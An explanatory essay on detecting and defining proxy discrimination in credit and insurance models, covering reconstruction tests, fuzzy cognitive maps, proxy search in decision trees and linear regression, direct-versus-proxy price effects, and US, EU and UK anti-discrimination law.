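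Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested tabular foundation models, a newer type of model that learns from many tables in advance and then makes predictions for a new table from example rows, without retraining. One of these models, TabPFN, predicted the protected attribute with 72.5% accuracy in German Credit, 77.2% in a census table on income and 91.4% in one on public health insurance.

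Accuracy is hard to judge without the base rate, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, helps here. Together, the two scores imply that the larger group made up at most about two thirds of the rows in each of these tables, so the model did better than it would have by always guessing that group. In a fourth table, on diabetes, the model had an accuracy of 80.2% and an F1 score of 89.0%. Always guessing a group that makes up a share $p$ of the rows gives an accuracy of $p$ and an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.890 for $p = 0.802$. The model was almost certainly guessing the larger group nearly every time, so its 80.2% accuracy is no evidence that the other columns encode the protected attribute.

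Kenfack and colleagues also tested correlation removal, which adjusts each column until its linear correlation with the protected attribute is zero. Afterward, TabPFN predicted the protected attribute with 100% accuracy in all eight of their tables. They conclude that TabPFN detects the adjustment itself.

Suppose half the people in a table are women, everyone's weekly hours are whole numbers, and men work 6.5 hours more on average. The adjustment equalises the averages by adding 3.25 to each woman's hours and subtracting 3.25 from each man's, so every woman's value now ends in .25 and every man's in .75. A screen based on Pearson's correlation would pass this column, but a decision tree could predict gender from it perfectly. In the census income table, the adjustment nearly doubled the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

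### From reconstruction to unequal decisions

A low reconstruction error means that some decision rule could treat the groups very differently. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) worked out exactly how this error relates to disparate impact under the American four-fifths guideline, which sets the threshold at 0.8.

Suppose a lender approves a share $m$ of the men and a smaller share $w$ of the women. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused. This guess is wrong for the refused men and the approved women, so

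$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{(1-m)+w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m-w}{2}$$

Disparate impact means that $m$ is at least $1.25w$, so the gap $m-w$ is at least $w/4$ and the balanced error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{w}{8}$$

The decisions depend only on the unprotected columns, so the best predictor of gender from those columns has an error no higher than this. If the lowest achievable error is above the threshold, no rule that uses only these columns and approves at least a share $w$ of the women can have disparate impact against them.

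If the lowest achievable balanced error is 0.45, approval rates for men and women can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lender that approves 70% of women could then approve at most 80% of men, an acceptable ratio of 0.875, but one that approves only 10% of women could approve 20% of men, a ratio of 0.5. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a rule can have disparate impact even when its balanced error is arbitrarily close to one half. For example, a lender that approved 1% of men and no women would have a balanced error of 0.495. A poor reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence against disparate impact when approvals are rare.

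A low error in predicting the protected attribute proves only that a discriminatory rule is possible. With the "relationship" column in Adult, for example, a lender could approve only husbands, who include 60% of the men and one of the 16,192 women. The low error doesn't show whether a lender's model does anything similar.

Feldman and colleagues tried the test on Adult, on German Credit with age split at 25, and on a set of firefighters' promotion exams. They adjusted the columns by increasing amounts to weaken the encoding, and trained three types of model on each version. When the reconstruction error was above the threshold, the models' decisions met the four-fifths guideline, apart from a few borderline cases. However, they first removed all columns with unordered categories, because their adjustment method requires an order. In Adult, this excluded "relationship", marital status and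 occupation, the strongest proxies for sex, so their results are weak evidence about the full table.

The guarantee also requires the best possible classifier, and nobody can be sure of having found it. Feldman and colleagues propose a linear model for the test. For the gym customers, that model would have an error of 0.5, so the test would certify the table as safe, although a decision tree could use it to refuse every woman. They note that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive, so improvements in modelling help auditors as well as lenders.

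### What a poor score leaves open

If a model predicts the protected attribute little better than guessing, a different model or more training rows might still do better. The score is also noisier when the table is small. With 200 held-out rows, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

The score is also an average over everyone, so a value that few people have barely changes it. Only 1% of people have the code, all of them women, so even the best model using only that code would have a balanced error of 0.49. The lender can look for such cases by checking how often the model is right on the held-out rows where it is most confident.

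A model sometimes predicts the protected attribute poorly because the training rows and the new rows don't match. When Kenfack and colleagues applied correlation removal only to the example rows, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting the attribute in the census income table fell from 77.2% to 53.8%, although the new rows were unchanged. In German Credit, accuracy fell to 37.8%, worse than a coin toss. This mismatch may help make a lending model fairer, but the low accuracy it causes doesn't show that the columns contain no information about the protected attribute.

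### Fuzzy cognitive maps

Nápoles and colleagues consider all the columns at once in a different way, using a fuzzy cognitive map, a network with one node for each column of German Credit, including the protected ones. The weight of each link is the strength of the association between the two columns it connects, ignoring its sign. The user gives some unprotected columns a starting activation between 0 and 1, which spreads along the links in rounds until the values settle. The final activation of the gender node is supposed to measure implicit bias regarding gender.

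If $a^{(t)}$ is the list of activations after round $t$ and $W$ is the table of weights, each round computes

$$a^{(t+1)} = \phi\,\frac{a^{(t)}W}{\lVert a^{(t)}W\rVert} + (1-\phi)\,a^{(0)}$$

Multiplying by $W$ gives each node the sum of the other nodes' activations, weighted by the links, plus its own. The division scales the values so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps them from growing. The parameter $\phi$ sets how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the starting values. At $\phi = 1$ the network is fully recurrent, meaning that the starting values enter only in the first round.

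In a three-column example, gender has an association of 0.3 with both housing and employment, housing and employment have an association of 0.1 with each other, and every column has an association of 1 with itself. If only housing is active at the start, the activations of gender, housing and employment are 0.29, 0.95 and 0.10 after one round, and 0.48, 0.85 and 0.22 after two. They settle at 0.66, 0.53 and 0.53. The final values are the same if only employment is active at the start.

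The reason is that repeated multiplication by a table favours one pattern. An eigenvector of $W$ is a list of activations that keeps its proportions when multiplied by $W$ and only changes in size, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. Any starting list is a sum of eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with some coefficients $c_1, c_2, \dots$, so after $t$ rounds the activations are proportional to

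$$c_1v_1 + c_2\left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^{t}v_2 + c_3\left(\frac{\lambda_3}{\lambda_1}\right)^{t}v_3 + \dots$$

If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, every term but the first shrinks towards zero, so the network ends at the dominant eigenvector $v_1$. Nápoles and colleagues prove this by showing that their rule is the same as a standard method for computing that eigenvector. A column's value in $v_1$ is proportional to the weighted sum of all columns' values, where the weights are its associations with them. Network scientists use the same quantity, called eigenvector centrality, to measure how well connected a node is.

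The final value for gender measures how strongly gender is connected to the other columns, especially to well-connected ones. The loan outcome isn't in the network, so reversing every good and bad label in German Credit wouldn't change the result. Nápoles and colleagues consider this an advantage because the recorded decisions may be biased, but it also means the network can't show whether anyone was treated worse.

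### What the maps found

In the 2022 journal version of their study, Nápoles and colleagues ran three scenarios, activating the columns most closely linked to age in the first, foreign-worker status in the second and gender in the third. At $\phi = 1$, all three scenarios ended at the same values, and gender's value, about 0.22, was higher than those of age and foreign-worker status. They interpreted this as more bias regarding gender than age. However, the squares of the 20 activations add up to 1, so if all the columns were equally connected, each would have a value of $1/\sqrt{20}$, which is also about 0.22, and this means gender is about as connected as a typical column.

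They also suggest that a decision-maker could halve the gender bias in the first scenario by setting $\phi$ to 0.6, which lowers gender's value to 0.11. But $\phi$ is a setting of the simulation and has no effect on loans. Gender's starting activation is zero in these scenarios, so lowering $\phi$ moves its final value towards zero whatever the data contain.

When the protected columns were replaced with groups, people under 30 had the highest value and single men also scored high. As support, the paper cites the fact that people under 30 account for 137 of the 300 bad loans but only 234 of the 700 good ones. This difference in outcomes is real, but the map could not have detected it.

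Grau and colleagues reached the opposite ranking in 2023, and their switch from the mixed-scale weights to Cramér's V is enough to reverse the ranking. The published associations with the other columns sum to 1.44 for gender and 1.03 for age in the first study, and to 2.02 for gender and 2.27 for age in the second.

Summing each column's associations with the other columns also comes close to the map's result for Adult. The total is 2.51 for sex and 1.25 for race, a ratio of two to one. For one of the two people that Grau and colleagues examined, the map gave about 0.30 for sex and about 0.14 for race. They started the map from SHAP values, which estimate how much each column contributed to a trained model's prediction for that person. The income labels therefore influenced the starting point, and at $\phi = 0.8$ some of that influence remained. For the other person, race started much higher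 than sex, but sex still ended up about twice as high as race.

Repeated information inflates the map's values. If a table contains two copies of the housing column, the map links gender to both and gender's total association rises, although the table reveals no more about gender than it would with one copy. The second copy does not improve a reconstruction model's predictions of gender.

Nápoles and colleagues designed the map partly for cases where several columns encode bias together, because they consider pairwise analysis insufficient there. But each weight is still calculated from only two columns. For the gym customers, the links from gender to branch and to time of day both have a weight of zero, so activating those two columns leaves gender's value at zero, no matter how many rounds the network runs.

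## Whether the model uses the encoding, and when that is discrimination

Association measures and reconstruction tests show how well a table's columns reveal a protected attribute (proxy capacity), but not whether a model's output depends on that information (proxy use).

Suppose a lender scores applicants with

$$\text{score} = 500 + 2 \times \text{income} - 30 \times \text{break} + 0 \times \text{title}$$

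where income is in thousands, "break" is 1 for anyone who has had a career break, and "title" is 1 for "Ms" and 0 for "Mr". Title reveals gender perfectly, so its Cramér's V is 1, but its weight is zero and changing it never changes a score. Career breaks reveal much less. If 40% of the women and 5% of the men have had one, and the groups are equal in size, V is 0.42. Yet this column lowers women's average score by 10.5 points relative to men's. A screen based on V would put title at the top of its list and career breaks well below it.

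Weerts and colleagues note that a fitted model may not use a revealing column, either because the column does not help to predict the target or because a method that penalises complexity selects more informative columns instead. The lender has to check the weight on title again whenever it refits the model, since it may no longer be zero.

The simplest test of whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature in a person's row, keep the others fixed, and run the model again. This requires only query access to the model, but it can miss indirect effects. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model for software engineers that gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the subject barely changes the score, even though people who study software engineering start programming earlier and so gain more experience.

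The test can also detect use when the overall effect is zero. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the example of a model that adds two columns, where the second always equals minus the first, so they cancel out. Changing only the first column changes the output, but it also creates a combination of values that no real person has.

### Looking inside a model for proxies

A model can also build a proxy from several columns, or from part of one. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore examine a model's intermediate steps, such as a single condition in a decision tree or a whole branch. Their procedure for each step is:

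1. Record the result of the step for every person in the table.
2. Measure the association between these results and the protected attribute.
3. Replace each person's result with that of a randomly chosen person, leave the rest of the model alone, and count how often the final decision changes. This share is the step's influence.
4. Flag the step if its association and its influence both exceed chosen thresholds.

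The measure of association is mutual information divided by the joint entropy of the two variables. It reaches 1 only if each variable determines the other.

Suppose a city has four equally large zip codes. Two are entirely white and two are entirely Black, and half the people in each zip code have shown strong interest in a loan. Three possible lending rules give the following results.

| Lending rule | Association of the zip code condition with race | Influence | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
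|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the two white areas | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Approve one white area and one Black area | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Approve interested people in white areas and uninterested people in Black areas | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Zip code predicts race equally well in all three cases. The second rule doesn't use that information, because its condition mixes the races evenly. The third rule does, but the effect doesn't show in approval rates, which are equal even though the bank offers loans to the Black applicants who are least likely to want them. Datta and colleagues give a similar example of a masked proxy, which comparing outcomes cannot detect.

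They also trained a decision tree on Adult without the gender column and treated a prediction of high income as an approved loan. The tree's first condition split on "relationship", which was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the predictions. They had converted the categories to numbers, and if they numbered them alphabetically, this split separated husbands from everyone else. Their repair procedure replaces parts of a model with constants, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. In this tree, it replaced a condition on education further down. The relationship condition stayed in the model, but its influence fell below the threshold.

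Datta and colleagues leave the final decision about each flagged step to a person. For example, a decision tree trained without gender on a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people had joblessness as its first condition. Joblessness was more closely associated with gender than the tree's final decisions were. They suggest that a lender could justify its use as a business necessity.

The procedure needs access to the model's internals, and it can miss many weak proxies that have a large influence only in combination. A developer who wants to hide a proxy can also rewrite the model to defeat it. This last problem has no complete solution. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use, so their definition depends on how the model is written. Two lenders whose models make identical decisions could therefore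 get different verdicts.

### Proxies in linear regression

Linear regression has no branches, but one can still divide it into parts. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a part of the model $\hat y = \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_nx_n$ as any sum

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1x_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nx_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

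so each term can enter fully, partly or not at all. The association of $P$ with the protected attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is $\mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$.

Under this definition, a combination of features can be a proxy even if no single feature is strongly correlated with the protected attribute. Suppose $x_2$ is unrelated to gender and has a standard deviation of 1.5, and $x_1$ equals $x_2$ for men and $x_2 + 1$ for women. If half the people are women, the squared correlation with gender is 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But if a model includes the term $10x_1 - 10x_2$, that term adds 10 points for every woman and none for men, so its squared correlation with gender is 1.

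There are infinitely many possible parts, so Yeom and colleagues turn the search into a geometric problem. Each term of the model becomes an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. Parts that correlate strongly enough with the protected attribute lie inside a cone around its arrow, or around the opposite arrow if the correlation is negative. The most influential proxy is the longest arrow inside these cones.

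Finding the longest arrow exactly is not a convex problem, so standard solvers can't guarantee the right answer. Yeom and colleagues replace its length with an upper bound, the sum of the lengths of its terms. This gives a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers handle quickly. If the upper bound is below the influence threshold, the model contains no proxy. The test can still flag a model that has no proxy, because the bound may be above the threshold when the true length is not.

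Their first test concerned the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago Police Department used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They could not access the model, so they trained a linear regression to imitate its scores from the same eight inputs, using data on 290,085 people. The regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. Among parts of the regression whose squared correlation with race was at least 0.02, the largest influence was 0.23. This fell to 0.04 when the correlation threshold was raised to 0.04, and to zero at a threshold of 0.07. The convex version overstated the influence by a factor of three to four.

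Yeom and colleagues also allow an analyst to exempt a column whose use has a good justification. They exempted gang membership because it is a plausible cause of involvement in violence, and no remaining proxy then had a squared correlation with race of 0.033 or more. The exemption is debatable because a police record of gang membership may also reflect whom the police watch. The imitation could also have missed some proxies, since it left 20% of the variance unexplained.

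The second dataset covers 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a regression to predict violent crime from 90 columns, after removing those that directly measure race. Their protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. One part of the model, built from 58 columns, had an influence of 0.34 and a squared correlation of 0.85 with this attribute, compared with 0.73 for the best single column. Another part had a squared correlation of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the final predictions. Other terms in the model cancelled most of it. Exempting any one column made little difference, because others could replace it.

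They also report that the model amplifies racial bias, since the squared correlation with race was 0.48 for actual crime rates and 0.65 for predicted ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regression's predictions leave out the noise and so vary less than the outcomes. If the columns determine a community's racial make-up almost completely, the squared correlation rises by a factor of $1/R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in crime that the model explains, even when the average relationship between race and crime stays the same. An $R^2$ of 0.74 would produce this increase.

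### Splitting a price into direct and proxy effects

Both tests flag a part of a model that is influential and associated with the protected attribute, even if it is influential for a reason other than that association. Income could fail both tests in a lending model because it predicts repayment and women earn less. In *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) separate these two kinds of influence in insurance pricing.

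Let $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ be the expected claims of a man and a woman with features $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the share of women among people with those features. The best price without gender is then

$$\mu(x) = (1-h(x))\,\mu_0(x) + h(x)\,\mu_1(x)$$

A feature can change this price directly, by changing the expected claims of both sexes, or by proxy, by changing the inferred probability that the customer is a woman. For a small change in a numeric feature, the two effects are

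$$\text{direct} = (1-h)\,\mu_0' + h\,\mu_1', \qquad \text{proxy} = h'\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where a prime marks the rate of change. The proxy effect is zero if the feature carries no information about gender, or if men and women with the same features have the same expected claims.

For example, suppose expected claims in one occupation cost 100 for men and 108 for women, and 40% of its members are women. The price without gender is 103.20. In a second occupation the costs are 95 and 102.60, and 60% are women, so the price is 99.56, a change of −3.64. Changing the costs first and the share of women second gives a direct effect of −5.16 and a proxy effect of +1.52. The reverse order gives −5.24 and +1.60. Abootalebi and colleagues avoid this dependence on order by moving from one profile to the other in tiny steps and adding up the effects along the way. If the costs and the share of women change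 at constant rates, the effects are −5.20 and +1.56.

One of their illustrations uses a European insurance portfolio of about 172,600 policyholders, with gender and eleven other categorical columns whose meanings are confidential. They changed one column at a time for 1,000 randomly chosen policyholders. The median direct effect on the price was 9.6% of the average premium, while the median proxy effect, through gender, was only 0.24%. For 95% of the changes, the proxy effect was at most 1.11%.

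The proxy effects are small because gender had only a weak effect on expected claims and the other columns predicted gender poorly. Women's expected claim frequency was 7.7% higher than that of men with the same features, and the other columns predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.62. A proxy effect of 0.24% corresponds to a change of roughly three percentage points in the inferred probability of being a woman. Some of the effects also offset each other. One category was more common among women, which raised its price slightly by proxy, but it had far fewer claims.

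The split requires an insurer to know its customers' gender, at least for testing, and to estimate the gap in expected claims correctly. That estimate, like an estimate of a lender's gender penalty, can be wrong if the table leaves out a relevant column. Abootalebi and colleagues also warn against generalising from one portfolio, because the strength of proxies varies with the type of insurance and the protected attribute.

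### What makes a feature a proxy

People who agree on all these measurements can still disagree about which features are proxies. On the broadest view, any feature associated with a protected attribute is a proxy for it. An auditor could then go "proxy fishing", as Tschantz calls it in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, and accuse many features. A feature can also be associated with a protected attribute but be useful to the model for another reason. For example, a genetic test for sickle haemoglobin is associated with race, but a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia uses the test because the gene causes the disease. It would be odd to call this proxy discrimination by race, however strong the association.

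A causal definition, which Tschantz attributes to Kilbertus and colleagues, counts a feature as a potential proxy only if the protected attribute is among its causes. This rules out accidental correlations, but also some features that people would ordinarily call proxies. Suppose an employer avoids workers with high health-care costs by preferring applicants who are willing to collect shopping carts. Willingness to collect carts predicts low costs because good health causes both, but neither causes the other, so the definition would not count willingness as a proxy for costs.

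Prince and Schwarcz instead call a feature a proxy if its predictive power comes only from its link with the protected attribute. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, discusses their example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals the disease.

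Hellman objects that this account would not count zip code as a proxy for race in lending, because zip code also reflects income and wealth and so predicts repayment even among people of the same race. This is a strong objection to an all-or-nothing definition. A lender could avoid it by measuring how much of a feature's predictive power comes from the protected attribute, as the split into direct and proxy effects does.

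Other accounts depend on history or intention. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the question of when a link between a feature and a protected group is meaningful. Johnson argues that it is meaningful only if past discrimination against the group helps explain why the feature picks out the people it does. American constitutional law requires intention. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a Massachusetts law favouring veterans for state jobs was not sex discrimination, even though 97.7% of veterans were men, because the legislature had not adopted it in order to disadvantage women.

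These accounts give different answers for the support group and for a lending model that uses zip codes without anyone intending to exclude a racial group.

| What makes a feature a proxy | Support group, for genetic disease | Zip code, for race |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the protected attribute | Proxy | Proxy |
| The protected attribute is among its causes | Proxy | Proxy |
| It predicts only because of the association | Proxy | Not a proxy |
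| Past discrimination explains the link | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Someone chose it in order to select the group | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

Hellman thinks the common accounts of "proxy" all describe real uses of the word, and that the word itself cannot settle which account is best. The useful question is when a decision based on a feature should face the same scrutiny as one based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes. If discrimination requires a person to treat race as a reason, a machine-learning model will almost never use proxies unless someone instructs it to. If race only has to help cause the decision, models can use proxies all the time.

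In Hellman's own view, a decision is discrimination if race causes it, but a feature is a proxy only if using it expresses something similar to using the protected attribute. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women. A preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college doesn't express what a racial preference does, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip codes are less clear, because many people know their history in racist lending. This view explains why some proxies seem worse than others with the same statistics, but a lender can't calculate what a feature expresses, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about it.

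### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, which correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment includes choosing a neutral criterion because of its effect on a protected group. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require proof of that intention, but it fails if the criterion has an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma that had little to do with the work.

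A model that learns a proxy from data has no intention, so disparate impact has been the more natural basis for challenging it. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases, including those about credit and housing. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending its credit rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

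An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws.

Federal scrutiny of deliberate proxies has meanwhile increased. Hellman cites a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting, can be unlawful if they function as proxies and the recipient intends to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Federal enforcement is now less likely against an accidental proxy in a credit model and more likely against a criterion chosen to increase diversity.

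### Inextricable links in EU and UK law

Discrimination under European law doesn't require intent. Direct discrimination can almost never be justified, while indirect discrimination is lawful if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Using a neutral criterion can count as direct discrimination if the criterion has an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a link between pregnancy and sex, for example, and between marriage and sexual orientation where same-sex couples cannot marry.

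British courts apply a stricter test, "exact correspondence", under which everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The age difference harmed only some men, those aged 60 to 64, but the rule met the test because the difference harmed no women. The EU court has gone further, finding in *WABE* (2021) that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

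Weerts and colleagues conclude from these cases that direct discrimination by proxy requires a nearly deterministic link, not just a statistical one. Courts often ask whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic. In Adult, "Husband" and "Wife" almost certainly pass this test for sex. Birth in Laos probably fails it for race, even though all 23 people born there are in one racial category, because the EU court held in 2017 that country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin. Occupation and housing would also fail, so a claim about them would have to be for indirect discrimination.

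Besides having this capacity, the criterion must have had a significant influence on the worse treatment. An English tribunal rejected a claim of direct sex discrimination from a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that she would not have lost her job if she had been a man, but the tribunal found that the reason was the end of the relationship. A claimant against a lender would similarly have to show that the model lowered her score because of "Wife", and a large V between that column and sex wouldn't be enough.

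Weerts and colleagues don't present their two steps as proof that a model is fair. Courts have applied the idea of an inextricable link inconsistently, and it is unclear how they would treat columns that reveal sex only in combination.

### What lenders do with revealing features

Lenders usually act on a feature's capacity to encode a protected attribute, without testing whether the model uses that encoding. According to Sharma, the practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* sort features into green, yellow and red lists using an informal statistical check for high correlation with a protected attribute and a judgement about whether the feature is acceptable. Lenders typically remove the features they identify as proxies.

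These lists are easy to apply and explain to a regulator, and a lender can use them before building a model. But in the opening example, they would remove the title column, which had no effect, and could leave in the career-break column, which lowered women's scores. They also miss combinations of columns, and removing a feature loses whatever else it predicts. A long credit history, for instance, reveals age but also helps predict repayment.

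Sharma's test had flagged the lack of a high-school diploma in the newer census table, which covers California. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When Sharma removed the education column, the model's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887.

Sharma proposes adjusting such a feature instead. For credit history, one could simply cap the number of years. The general method adds a correction to each person's value:

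$$x_{\text{adj}} = x + g(\text{other columns})$$

Training fits $g$ to reduce both the highest share of the protected group in any region of the adjusted feature and the average squared correction. A weight on the average squared correction controls how far the values may move. Training requires the protected attribute, but the lender doesn't need it to score new applicants.

| Education column | Highest share of the group in any region | AUC gained over removal | Share of the gain kept |
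|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Small adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Large adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Random noise, moderate | 25.6% | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Random noise, strong | 19.5% | −0.0003 | none |

A neural network produced the adjustments in the table, and a version based on decision trees performed about equally well. Sharma compared them with random noise, which removed nearly all of the education column's value before it hid the group as well as a medium adjustment did.

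This comparison makes the adjustment look better than it is, because the adjustment, unlike noise, doesn't necessarily destroy information. The lender's model receives both the adjusted feature and the other columns, and $g$ depends only on those columns. A flexible enough model can therefore learn to subtract $g$ and recover the original education level. Some of the accuracy that the adjustment preserves may come from the model partly undoing it.

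Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only what each feature reveals on its own, and doesn't claim that an adjusted feature complies with the law. A lender could check whether the columns together still reveal race by trying to predict it from all of them, before and after the adjustment. With a flexible enough model and enough rows, the predictions would be equally accurate both times.
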